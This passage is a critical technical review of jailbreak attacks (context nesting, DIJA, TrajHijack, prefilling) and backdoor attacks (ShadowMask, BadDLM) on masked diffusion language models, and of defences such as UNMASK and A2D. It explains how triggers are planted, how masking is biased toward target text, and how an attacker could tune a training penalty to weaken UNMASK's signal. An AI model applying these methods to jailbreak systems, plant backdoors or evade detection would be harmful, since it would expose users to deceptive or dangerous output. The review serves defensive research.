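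They then used the nesting without the rewording. They put each request, unchanged, into a larger completion task in one of six formats, chosen at random. Three came from ReNeLLM (code, tables and continuous text), and GPT-4o wrote three more for JSON, Markdown and YAML. In a harmless version, someone might ask the model that declines to give recipes to complete a table of breakfast dishes, with the method for pancakes as one of the empty cells. The attack needs no second language model and no repeated attempts.

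The table gives success rates as judged by a classifier. LLaDA-1.5's results are within three points of LLaDA's, except on direct requests and AutoDAN-Turbo, where they differ by up to five.

| Attack | LLaDA, JailbreakBench | Dream, JailbreakBench | LLaDA, HarmBench | Dream, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 15% | 0% | 22% | 1% |
| PAIR | 18% | 8% | 33% | 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 12% | 5% | 8% | 1% |
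| ReNeLLM | 63% | 11% | 44% | 6% |
| Context nesting | 86% | 33% | 78% | 14% |
| DIJA | 81% | 90% | 55% | 58% |

Context nesting beats every other prompt-level attack in the table. On LLaDA it also beats DIJA, even though it has no control over the answer region. On Dream, however, DIJA leads by 57 points on one benchmark and 44 on the other. Wen and colleagues' results for ReNeLLM follow the same pattern.

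The DIJA figures appear to come from Wen and colleagues' paper, so the comparison uses results from two experimental set-ups. Direct requests to LLaDA succeeded 15 per cent of the time in He and colleagues' JailbreakBench tests and never in Wen and colleagues'. A five-point lead over DIJA on that benchmark therefore means little, although the 23-point lead on HarmBench is harder to dismiss. The ReNeLLM figures for LLaDA differ from the earlier ones by up to 17 points, but those for Dream match almost exactly, including the mean harm scores, so the Dream results may not be an independent replication.

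He and colleagues explain the success of nesting by multiplying the measured α values for all steps. The product is well below 1 for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, and close to 1 for ReNeLLM and context nesting. But each α is one distance divided by the one before, so their product is the last distance divided by the first. A product near 1 means that safety phrases were about as rare at the end as at the beginning. This is another way of saying that the model did not refuse, and it doesn't explain why.

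A possible cause is that a half-finished table or program leads the model to complete it, much as DIJA's frame does. DIJA puts its frame in the answer region. Nesting puts the frame in the prompt and leaves the answer region blank, so the model can still refuse or fill the table with something harmless. Dream may do this more often than LLaDA. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same unfinished table, once in the prompt and once in the answer region.

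Nesting is not specific to diffusion models, since ReNeLLM's developers designed it for autoregressive ones. That may be why it also works on Gemini Diffusion, whose noise process Google has not made clear. He and colleagues tried ten JailbreakBench requests on that model and obtained unsafe answers to five. They had to enter the prompts by hand because Google offered no public API, and they call the result preliminary. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 81 per cent, so the test shows that nesting can work on a commercial diffusion model but gives little idea of how often.

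### Prefilling, the nearest autoregressive relative

Template and trajectory attacks closely resemble prefilling, an attack on autoregressive models in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues as though it had written them. The request stays openly harmful, as it does in DIJA and TrajHijack.

Singh used the same opening phrases for prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B and for TrajHijack on LLaDA, with 159 HarmBench requests for each:

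| Measure | TrajHijack on LLaDA | Prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score of 4 or 5 | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| Harm score of 5 | 62.3% | 44.0% |
| Harm score of 3 or more | 88.1% | 73.6% |
| Mean harm score | 4.1 | 3.64 |

The difference in success rate is within the margin of error, because the 95 per cent interval for LLaDA runs from 69.2 to 82.4. The difference in top scores is too large to be due to chance. Singh attributes it to two-sided context, which lets LLaDA fit each word to the text around it. On this account, Llama more often hedges partway through and produces answers that score 3.

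Singh's own figures contradict the second part. Subtracting the first row of the table from the third shows that 1.3 per cent of Llama's answers scored exactly 3, compared with 12.0 per cent of LLaDA's. When prefilling failed, Llama's answers nearly always scored 1 or 2, which suggests plain refusals. When it succeeded, Llama's answers scored 4 more often than LLaDA's did. Differences in the two models' training could explain this as well as two-sided context could, and a comparison of only one model of each kind can't separate the two explanations.

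The unexplained discrepancy in Singh's results for LLaDA also affects the comparison. If the lower figure of 27.7 per cent for this type of opening is correct, prefilling is far more effective than TrajHijack with the same words.

Singh argues that TrajHijack differs in kind from prefilling, because it has to erase a refusal before it can insert anything, while prefilling writes where the model has written nothing. The difference seems to be one of timing, since Zhang and colleagues usually succeeded against LLaDA by placing an agreeable opening before decoding began, when there was nothing to erase. Someone running an autoregressive model could likewise wait for it to begin refusing, delete the refusal and write an opening in its place.

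Prefilling fixes only the start of an answer, whereas a template attack can also fix words in the middle and at the end.

#### Access to prefilling

Singh also claims that the APIs of autoregressive models do not allow prefilling, whereas Mercury 2 exposes its intermediate states. If that were true, diffusion models would be more open to attack than autoregressive models in commercial use.

Prefilling still works on recent models. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3 per cent of the time. When they opened its answer with the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent of requests.

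This result does not by itself refute Singh's claim about services. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November 2026, five days before FAR.AI published its findings. Anyone who runs the weights can write the opening, regardless of what Moonshot's service allows.

DeepSeek's service is a better counterexample. It has a test version of "chat prefix completion", which continues an answer that the customer has begun, according to *FIM & Prefix Completion*, the documentation of UniLM.jl, a library for calling language models. By contrast, Kien Do, a developer at the security firm TrendAI, quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that the company has "no plans to allow pre-fill". Singh's claim is therefore true of OpenAI but not of autoregressive services in general.

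### What commercial diffusion services allow

Mask attacks need access that commercial services provide less often than open models do. Inception, which sells the Mercury models, publishes the most detailed documentation.

Inception Labs' *Create a chat completion* describes a chat service that takes a list of messages and returns an answer, with options for tools, reasoning and structured output. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many providers, lists the settings it forwards to Inception, and none of them would place mask tokens in the answer or fix words there. A customer could type the characters "[MASK]" into a message, but Inception's software determines whether they become a special token or remain ordinary text.

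Structured output lets customers partly control the answer's form. Inception Labs' *Structured Outputs* explains how to make Mercury 2 follow a JSON schema, which specifies the names and types of the fields. The customer's field names then appear in the answer, as a template's headings do. Ma and colleagues are referring to this feature when they say that MaskForge could work through an ordinary interface. A schema offers less control than a template because the customer does not choose the number of masks or place free text between the fields.

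Infilling comes closer. Inception Labs' *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion* describes a service that takes the code before a gap and, optionally, the code after it, and uses the Mercury Edit 2 model to fill the gap. For example, if a programmer sends the first line of a function that adds up a shopping bill and a later line that prints the total, the model writes the calculation.

Here the customer fixes the text on both sides of a gap, but each request allows only one gap. In Wen and colleagues' tests, that limit weakened DIJA but did not stop it. They used a general chat model, so their results don't show how a code model would behave. Malicious code would be the obvious thing to test. Infilling is also not unique to diffusion models, since UniLM.jl lists the same feature for DeepSeek.

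#### Reading the drafts without changing them

Inception's chat service has an option called "diffusing", which shows customers the answer as it develops. According to Inception Labs' *Streaming & Diffusion*, whose examples use the newer Mercury 3, each message in the stream contains the full text at its current stage of refinement. Singh calls this an attack surface and says it reveals enough for variants of TrajHijack.

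But the documented option only streams drafts to the customer. It provides no way to send back an edited draft, which TrajHijack would require. If a customer submitted an edited draft as a new message, that text would become part of the prompt, and the model would start a new answer.

Reading the drafts could still help an attacker a little. They could try different wordings and see which ones delay a refusal, even when the final answers are all refusals. The drafts might also contain words that the finished answer leaves out. He and colleagues saw words of agreement appear and disappear in LLaDA-1.5's drafts, although these are harmless without the content that would follow them.

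#### Attacks shown on a commercial service

Of the attacks compared here, only context nesting has a reported success on a commercial diffusion model, where it produced the five unsafe answers from Gemini Diffusion. It is a prompt-level attack and uses no masks. The success rates for DIJA, PAD, MaskForge, RMT-Jailbreak, the anchoring attack and TrajHijack all come from open models, where the researchers controlled the decoding software. Singh informed Inception before publishing TrajHijack but reports no test on Mercury, and calls it an urgent question whether the attack's compliance phrases work on closed models.

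## Backdoors planted through the masking process, and how to find them

The attacks described so far come from the model's user, who knows what the answer will contain and wants it. With a backdoor, the attacker acts during training, and the user is the victim. A backdoored model behaves normally until a signal called the trigger appears in the prompt, then produces output the attacker chose in advance.

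Suppose a supplier has trained a cooking model to recommend Hill Farm flour whenever a prompt contains the word "marigold". A user who asks for a pancake recipe gets an ordinary one, but if they mention decorating the pancakes with marigold petals, they get an equally good recipe that includes the planted recommendation. Nothing in the answer reveals the backdoor, and the model's output was honest in every earlier test. Backdoors are therefore the clearest way to get deceptive output from these models. A template attack can also produce false text, but the first person to read that text is the one who set up the attack.

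To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs control over training. The attacker could be a supplier of weights, a company that sells fine-tuning, or an intruder in either one's systems. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a victim who downloads a model after checking only how well it writes. Once the model is in use, the trigger works through an ordinary prompt. A service can block template attacks by stopping customers from placing masks in the answer, but this does not protect against a backdoor already in the weights.

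A rare trigger word is unlikely to come up in testing, but the attacker has to get it into the victim's prompt, perhaps through a document that the victim pastes in. A common word activates the backdoor for more people but is easier to discover.

The idea of planting backdoors this way came from image generation. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) planted backdoors in image models by changing both the training data and the steps that add and remove noise. Two attacks published in May 2026, ShadowMask and BadDLM, change the masking process in a similar way.

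### ShadowMask: a second starting point

Ordinary data poisoning changes only the training examples. The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts and the chosen text to the answers to those prompts, and the training software masks these examples like any others. The attacker can do this without access to the software, for instance by adding examples to a public dataset.

ShadowMask, the attack by Cao and colleagues, also changes what the software puts in place of hidden words. Normally the software uses only masks, so the model has a single starting state. In the poisoned examples, the trigger can replace the mask. From "Mix the [MASK] with [MASK]", the cooking model would learn to restore "flour" and "milk", while from "Buy marigold Farm marigold" it would learn to restore "Hill" and "flour". The trigger becomes a second starting state, with its own path to the attacker's text. This requires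 the attacker to control the training software as well as the data.

Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on a small model of 139 million parameters, using two text collections and two pairs of trigger and target. One target was a sentence and the other a short destructive command. An attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced the target exactly. These are averages over the four combinations:

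| Share of training examples poisoned | ShadowMask, trained from scratch | Data poisoning, trained from scratch | ShadowMask, fine-tuned | Data poisoning, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 2% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 77% | 93% | 15% |
| 1% | 97% | 81% | 95% | 42% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 93% | 95% | 66% |

ShadowMask's advantage is largest when the attacker can poison very little data or starts from an already trained model. Cao and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that data poisoning is ineffective against masked diffusion models. With 2.5 per cent of the examples poisoned, data poisoning succeeded 86 to 98 per cent of the time in models trained from scratch. In fine-tuned models, it planted the short command about 91 per cent of the time and the sentence about 41 per cent.

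The explanation in terms of a second starting state is also incomplete. The trigger could fill many of the hidden positions in a poisoned training example, but in the tests it appeared only once, in a sequence that otherwise started as masks. The model must therefore have learned to respond to a single trigger among ordinary masks, which the mathematical description of the attack does not cover.

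On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, ShadowMask succeeded on every triggered prompt. On 256 clean prompts, a judge model accepted 82.0 per cent of the backdoored model's answers and 85.3 per cent of those from a model given the same fine-tuning without a backdoor. The difference is about eight answers and could be due to chance, so a buyer who tested only normal performance would have little reason to reject the backdoored model.

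#### Simple remedies

The most obvious remedy for a suspect downloaded model is to train it further on clean text. Cao and colleagues tried this on the small model for up to 75,000 steps. They conclude that ShadowMask's backdoor is more persistent than one planted by data poisoning, but they give no success rates, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor survived. They did not repeat the test on LLaDA.

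Deleting random words from the prompt did not help much either. With fewer than 10 per cent of the words removed, the attack's success rate mostly stayed above 90 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect, because deleting 5 per cent of the words removes a one-word trigger only one time in twenty. Deleting more words damaged normal answers.

Rewording each prompt with another language model cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 94.9 per cent, while the share of acceptable answers to clean prompts fell from 82.8 to 66.4 per cent. The trigger in this test was an emoji, and the rewording model kept it in the example Cao and colleagues give. A trigger that was an ordinary word might survive rewording less often.

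### BadDLM: more practice on the chosen words

Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *BadDLM*, keep the mask as the only replacement and change how often it falls on particular words. Only hidden words teach the model anything, and ordinary masking hides a brand name in a poisoned answer no more often than "and" or "the", so the link between trigger and brand gets little practice. BadDLM hides the target words more often:

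$$r' = \frac{c\,r}{1 - r + c\,r}$$

Here r is the normal masking rate, r′ is the rate for the target words, and c, which is above 1, multiplies the odds of masking. If r is 0.5 and c is 3, r′ is 0.75, so in "Stir in Hill Farm flour" the software would mask "Hill" three times out of four and "Stir" half the time. Zhai and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to keeping the normal masking and giving more weight to cases where it happens to mask more of the target words.

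BadDLM's main addition is its range of targets. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data:

| What the trigger causes | LLaDA, BadDLM | LLaDA, ordinary | Dream, BadDLM | Dream, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brand name in shopping advice | 91.2% | 38.5% | 94.1% | 45.1% |
| A toxic, negative tone | 94.5% | 42.4% | 93.2% | 48.9% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 91.8% | 48.4% | 91.3% | 52.4% |
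| An inserted payload in program code | 94.8% | 52.4% | 90.5% | 53.8% |

Cao and colleagues did not compare ShadowMask with data poisoning on a large model, and these results also fill that gap. General-ability scores fell by no more than 0.2 points from their starting values of 65.5 on LLaDA and 67.2 on Dream. Zhai and colleagues report that BadDLM also resists existing backdoor defences.

The brand name is the most deceptive of the four targets, because the rest of the advice can be sound. The backdoor is also hard to detect from a single answer, because Dream named the same brand in 5.8 per cent of its answers before anyone had tampered with it.

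The backdoor for harmful requests needs no harmful training data, so screening the data for dangerous content would not reveal it. Zhai and colleagues trained the model on ordinary instructions, some of which contained a trigger and were paired with step-by-step answers. After training, the trigger led the model to comply with harmful requests too. The attack resembles PAD, in which an attacker fixes a few connecting words in the answer, except that here the model writes the structure itself.

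*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the released BadDLM models with a different judge and found success rates of 87 to 100 per cent. The check isn't independent, since Zhai co-wrote the paper and several of the other authors worked on ShadowMask. The paper also reports that the LLaDA model with the harmful-request backdoor complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests without the trigger. It attributes this to LLaDA itself, but Zhai and colleagues measured only 1.2 per cent for the unmodified model. The judges differ, so either the new judge is more lenient or the tampering weakened refusals in general.

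### UNMASK: testing each word of the prompt

UNMASK, a defence by Wang and colleagues, checks a prompt before the model starts to answer. They call it the first backdoor defence for masked diffusion language models, but this holds only for text-only models. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier defence, DiSP, which masks influential parts of an input image.

UNMASK looks for a word that strongly affects the answer but has little connection to the rest of the prompt. It attaches a fully masked answer region to the prompt, then makes one copy for each prompt token, with that token masked, and one more with the whole prompt masked. The model runs one denoising step on the original and all the copies in a single batch.

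Each copy provides two measurements. The token's influence is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the answer with and without that token, averaged over the five answer positions that change most. An average over the whole answer would hide a trigger that changes only a brand name. Its independence comes from asking the model to restore the masked token. The suspicion score multiplies the two:

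$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times \frac{u}{u + c}$$

Here u is the probability that the model gives to the token when the whole prompt is masked, and c is its probability when the other words are visible. For the prompt "Marigold how do I make pancakes?", with invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Influence | u | c | u / (u + c) | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
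| Marigold | 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| pancakes | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The word "pancakes" rightly affects the answer, but its score stays low because the words "how do I make" make it much more likely to appear. An autoregressive model could not run this test directly, because it cannot use the words after the masked one.

Neither measurement is enough alone. Influence did no better than chance at detecting the brand-name backdoor in LLaDA. Independence caught 66 per cent of the ShadowMask triggers in LLaDA at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the combined score caught 99 per cent.

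#### Why the test uses a blank answer

While every answer position is masked, the prompt is the only thing that can shape the predictions. Once "Hill" is in the answer, the model may predict "Farm" whether or not the prompt contains "marigold", so the trigger's effect becomes harder to see. Wang and colleagues express this as

$$\Delta_t = D(P \,\|\, Q) - D(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)$$

P and Q are the probabilities of complete answers with and without the suspect token, and P_t and Q_t are those of the partial answers visible at step t. D is the KL divergence. Δ_t is the average difference that remains once the partial answer is known. It is largest when the answer is blank, because the second term is then zero, and it is zero when the answer is complete.

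Measurements on three backdoored LLaDA models are consistent with this. The trigger's influence peaked within the first eight of 128 steps for 86 to 99 of 100 prompts, depending on the backdoor. After 16 steps it had fallen to between 2 and 7 per cent of its starting value.

The formula describes complete answers, but UNMASK compares one position at a time, and Wang and colleagues show how this could miss a backdoor. Suppose a model answers "salt, salt" or "pepper, pepper" with equal probability when the trigger is present, and "salt, pepper" or "pepper, salt" with equal probability when it is absent. Each word is then equally likely at each position, with or without the trigger, so a test on a blank answer finds no difference, even though the model never gives the same answer with the trigger as without it. Wang and colleagues did not try to train such a backdoor.

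#### The threshold and the results

To set the threshold, the operator runs UNMASK on 50 prompts known to be clean and takes the third-highest score. This aims for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and doesn't require knowing the trigger. A new harmless prompt has a 3 in 51 chance, or 5.9 per cent, of scoring above the third-highest of 50 similar prompts, so the false-alarm rates of 5.2 to 7.6 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured on unpoisoned models are close to the expected rate.

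The tests covered 40 models, 32 backdoored using ShadowMask and eight using BadDLM. The detection rates below are for a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the clean test prompts. Ranges cover BadDLM's four targets.

| Attack and model | Triggers detected | False alarms on the unpoisoned model | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowMask, LLaDA | 99% | 6.7% | 99% | 0% |
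| ShadowMask, MMaDA | 99% | 5.5% | 96% | 0% |
| ShadowMask, LLaDA2.0-mini | 100% | 7.6% | 99% | 0% |
| ShadowMask, Dream | 100% | 6.1% | 99% | 0% |
| BadDLM, LLaDA | 100% | 5.2–7.2% | 88–100% | 0–5% |
| BadDLM, Dream | 95–100% | not listed | 87–99% | 0–4% |

UNMASK's average detection rate was 99.3 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for the best of seven methods adapted from other kinds of model. It also identified the right token in at least 94 per cent of triggered prompts in every group. A check took less than a second, while generating a single 128-token answer took 5 to 63 times as long as the check.

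False alarms matter more when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, 100,000 prompts would include 100 triggers and produce about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2 per cent of the flagged prompts would be real cases. A single flag also can't show that a model is backdoored, because some prompts exceed the threshold on any model. To check a flag, an operator could insert the suspect word into other prompts and see whether the same odd content keeps appearing.

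UNMASK requires access to the model's predicted probabilities and the ability to mask parts of the prompt. A company that hosts its own copy of the model can run the check itself, but a customer of a closed service usually has neither and must rely on the provider to run it.

#### Removing the backdoor

Once UNMASK has found the trigger, the operator can use the compromised model to repair itself. A frozen copy receives clean prompts and serves as the teacher. A second copy receives the same prompts with the trigger inserted and is trained to match the teacher's predictions. It also trains on the clean prompts to preserve its normal behaviour. Using 512 prompts without reference answers, Wang and colleagues cut the average attack success rate from 95 to 1 per cent. The average quality score on clean prompts barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5, although for Dream with the brand-name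 backdoor it fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

Because the teacher is the compromised model, the repair cannot correct faults that appear without the trigger. It also targets only the trigger the operator has found. Each model in the tests had one backdoor, so the effect on a second backdoor is untested.

#### Attackers who know about UNMASK

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence by changing how they planted BadDLM in LLaDA. The most direct method penalised the model during training if the trigger changed its first predictions, the change that UNMASK measures. They ran this test only on the backdoor that inserts code. The weakest penalty with a reported success rate cut that rate from 82 to 6 per cent, so the backdoor largely disappeared along with the signal. An even weaker penalty reduced the trigger's typical influence from 4.44 to 0.11, but they do not report the attack's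 success rate at that setting. An attacker would look for a penalty in that range, where the signal is faint and the backdoor might still work.

UNMASK detected all the triggered prompts even when Wang and colleagues used ordinary words from coding requests as triggers, including one that appeared in 23 per cent of the clean instructions. The backdoor with that word stayed inactive on the clean test prompts, which suggests that the model had learned to react to the word only at the start of a prompt, where the attack had placed it.

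Trigger phrases were harder for UNMASK to detect because it masks one token at a time. The rest of the phrase stays visible and can make the masked word look natural or keep the backdoor active. Detection was still perfect in eight of twelve tests with two- and three-word phrases, but it fell to 61 per cent for a three-word phrase that triggered the brand name, the lowest rate for any backdoor in these tests. The brand name is also the target that a user is least likely to notice.

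Wang and colleagues mention that attackers have used a prompt's grammar or style as a trigger in autoregressive models, but they did not test UNMASK against such triggers. A trigger of this kind might leave no single word for UNMASK to find.

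## Defences that retrain the model

Further training can remove a backdoor or teach a model to refuse in situations its original safety training did not cover. Several research teams have added training examples that contain half-written harmful answers, which ordinary refusal training lacks. The teams disagree about which part of the answer matters most and what the model should write in place of the harmful content.

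### Refusals trained on masked templates

Wen and colleagues tested a defence against DIJA, their own template attack. They took about 10,000 harmful instructions, split equally between the WildGuard and Circuit Breaker datasets, and used DIJA's software to turn each one into a masked template. After each template they added a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and masked its words. They then trained LLaDA to restore the refusal while leaving the template unchanged. For a model that declines recipes, a training example would contain a request for a pancake recipe, the line "Mix the flour with [MASK] and fry the batter in [MASK]", and a masked apology.

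These are DIJA's results on LLaDA before and after the training:

| Benchmark and judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, keywords | 96.3% | 33.8% |
| HarmBench, classifier | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| JailbreakBench, keywords | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| JailbreakBench, classifier | 81.0% | 25.0% |
| StrongREJECT, score out of 100 | 60.8 | 29.4 |

The training made DIJA much less effective but did not stop it. On HarmBench, the share of answers the classifier judged harmful was still nearly twice the 17.7 per cent recorded for direct requests to the original model. On JailbreakBench, the classifier judged 25 of the 100 answers harmful. Only 19 answers lacked a refusal phrase, so at least six of the harmful answers contained one.

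The layout of the training examples may explain this. If the refusal always followed the template, the model could learn to fill the gaps first and refuse afterwards. But Wen and colleagues also describe the refusal as replacing the harmful content in the gaps, so the exact layout is unclear.

The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 47.7 to 45.9. The largest drop was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 32.4 to 27.5. Scores on school mathematics rose slightly. Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to the lack of general data in the training mix, which a developer could add.

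Over-refusal is a bigger worry, and Wen and colleagues did not test for it. Every training example paired a masked template with a refusal, and they said they wanted the model to recognise the structure of the attack. But a harmless template such as "The museum opens at [MASK] and closes at six" has the same structure. A model trained only on harmful templates could learn to refuse infilling in general, and infilling is one of the main reasons to use a masked diffusion model. They also tested the defence only against DIJA, using templates from the same software that produced the training data, so the results do not show whether it would stop a different template attack.

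### A2D: an end marker in every gap

A refusal written in words does not fit into a short masked gap, so Jeung and colleagues make the refusal a single token. Their method, A2D ("Any-Order, Any-Step Defense"), trains the model to put [EOS] at every masked position in a harmful answer, whatever the gap's length.

The training data come from BeaverTails, a collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers. Of the 3,021 examples used, 1,733 are harmful requests with unsafe answers. The other 1,288 have safe answers, some to harmless requests and some to harmful ones. The main text of the paper gives the total as 30,000, which may count repetitions, since the model went through the set ten times.

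For each example, the software draws a masking rate at random and masks the answer accordingly, as in ordinary training. The only change is in what counts as the right token:

$$\text{loss} = \underset{\lambda,\,(x,y),\,z}{\text{average}}\;\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \in G(z)} -\log P(y_i^{*} \mid x, z)\right)$$

$$y_i^{*} = \begin{cases}\text{[EOS]} & \text{if the answer is in the harmful set}\\ y_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

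Here x is the request, y is the complete answer, z is y with some tokens masked, and G(z) is the set of masked positions. λ is the masking rate, and P is the probability the model assigns to a token.

Suppose the pancake recipe belongs to the harmful set, and the software masks two words to give "Mix the [MASK] with milk and fry the [MASK] in butter". Ordinary training would train the model to restore "flour" and "batter", whereas A2D trains it to predict [EOS] in both places. If the model gives "flour" a probability of 0.90 and [EOS] 0.01, the first gap adds about 0.1 to the sum in ordinary training and about 4.6 in A2D. The high loss pushes the model strongly towards [EOS]. If the training set also contained the museum notice as a safe answer, the target for its gap would still be "nine".

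The labels apply to whole answers, so even a masked "the" in a harmful answer gets [EOS] as its target. The model therefore has to assess the request and the visible text together, because a list of dangerous words wouldn't be enough. Because the masking rate varies, training covers everything from a fully masked answer to one with a single masked token.

Jeung and colleagues describe the result as a classifier hidden inside the language model:

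$$P(\text{[EOS]} \mid c) \approx h(c) \qquad P(v \mid c) \approx (1 - h(c))\cdot P_{\text{ordinary}}(v \mid c)$$

In these formulas, c is the visible context, h(c) is the model's estimate of how likely the context is to be harmful, and v is any token other than [EOS]. If h(c) is 0.95, the probability of a word such as "milk" falls from its ordinary 0.70 to 0.035, and [EOS] becomes by far the most likely token.

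They also tried three other tokens as the refusal signal: a reserved symbol the model had never been trained on, the common word "the" and the rarer word "claim". All three kept DIJA's success rate at or below 3.1 per cent. But their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were between 55.3 and 60.5, compared with 63.2 for [EOS]. Models already produce long runs of [EOS] to pad short answers, so they probably have less to relearn with [EOS].

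#### Results against known attacks

Jeung and colleagues compared A2D with several other kinds of fine-tuning on the first 160 HarmBench requests. The strongest alternative was preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same request. They used VRPO, a version that LLaDA's developers introduced with LLaDA-1.5. The table shows attack success rates.

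| Model and added training | Fixed attack prompts | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 14.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA, VRPO | 2.5% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| LLaDA, A2D | 2.1% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5, none | 12.7% | 70.6% | 58.3% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, VRPO | 11.0% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 57.3% | 72.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5, A2D | 5.0% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
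| Dream, none | 0.2% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Dream, VRPO | 0.0% | 4.0% | 28.5% | 12.7% | 68.1% |
| Dream, A2D | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A2D's advantage is largest against DIJA. On prompt-level attacks, preference optimisation sometimes comes close, as with PAIR on Dream and ReNeLLM on LLaDA. The effect of preference optimisation on DIJA varies widely across benchmarks. Against LLaDA trained with VRPO, DIJA succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time on HarmBench, 22.5 per cent on JailbreakBench and 11.3 per cent on AdvBench. With A2D, the rate was 1.3 per cent or less on all three.

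Preference optimisation also uses partly masked unsafe answers and makes the harmful words in their gaps less likely. That may be why it protects against DIJA better than standard refusal training. But it doesn't teach the model which token to use in a gap instead.

Training on safe answers alone made the models less safe. Afterwards, the fixed attack prompts succeeded on 44.0 per cent of requests to LLaDA, up from 14.6 per cent, and on 31.5 per cent of requests to Dream, up from 0.2 per cent. A company that fine-tunes a safe model on its own harmless data could also make it less safe.

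The order in which A2D-trained models filled positions made little difference to DIJA, whose success rate was at most 3.8 per cent under each of five decoding rules. The order mattered more for PAIR, which succeeded against LLaDA with A2D 22.5 per cent of the time when the model wrote from left to right and 8.8 per cent when it wrote from right to left.

Jeung and colleagues also designed a stress test that masks a single sentence of an otherwise complete harmful answer. Because the rest of the answer is in place, the model is likely to fill in the missing sentence. A2D reduced the success rate to zero on Dream and nearly zero on the two LLaDA models, while every other method tested left it above 60 per cent on Dream. The test resembles A2D's training, in which low masking rates also leave most of a harmful answer visible. The result therefore shows that the models learned what A2D was meant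 to teach, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to unfamiliar attacks.

The idea also applies to autoregressive models. A simplified version trains them to predict [EOS] after the beginning of a harmful answer. It reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 47.5 to 0.0 per cent on Qwen-2.5 and from 46.3 to 0.0 per cent on Llama-3.1, but the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded on 30.6 per cent of requests to Llama-3.1.

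#### Cost in ability and over-refusal

A2D had little effect on general ability. Average scores for general knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point on each model. Mathematics scores fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Programming scores rose by 2.4 points on LLaDA and 3.6 on LLaDA-1.5, and stayed the same on Dream. An A2D training step needs about a third of the computation of a VRPO step.

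On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, the A2D-trained models answered every prompt, whereas standard refusal training and VRPO led to some false refusals. The results are more mixed for OR-Bench, a larger over-refusal benchmark from which Jeung and colleagues took the 70 longest harmless prompts. These are the shares that each model answered:

| Added training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
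|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 45.7% | 14.3% |
| A2D | 47.1% | 54.3% | 12.9% |
| VRPO | 44.3% | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| Refusal training | 25.7% | 28.6% | 4.3% |

Jeung and colleagues say that A2D has the highest compliance across models, but this is true only of LLaDA-1.5. The original LLaDA and Dream answered more prompts than their A2D versions, and VRPO equalled A2D on Dream. The differences are small. With A2D, LLaDA answered six fewer of the 70 prompts and LLaDA-1.5 answered six more. Dream's compliance was already low before the training.

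Neither benchmark tests harmless infilling. A pharmacist might ask a model to fill in masked facts in a leaflet about an overdose, and the visible words would look alarming. A2D's training should help, because the model also learned to restore masked words in safe answers. But a false refusal would be hard to notice, because the software removes [EOS] from the output and the pharmacist would get a leaflet with unexplained blanks.

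#### Stopping before the answer begins

An A2D-trained model gives [EOS] a high probability when it detects harm, so software can use that probability to stop generation early. Jeung and colleagues check only the leftmost masked position in the first denoising step. Later positions would be misleading because a short harmless reply such as "okay" also has [EOS] after its first word.

On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals on AdvBench six times faster and caused false refusals on 1.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but caused more false refusals. Only refusals become faster, because harmless answers still need all their denoising steps. The method would therefore save an operator money mainly if many incoming requests were harmful.

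### Attacks on A2D-trained models

Jeung and colleagues measured a 0.0 per cent success rate for DIJA against a Dream model trained with A2D. Ma and colleagues found the defence much less effective. When they attacked an A2D-trained Dream model, DIJA succeeded 26 per cent of the time and their own attack, MaskForge, succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

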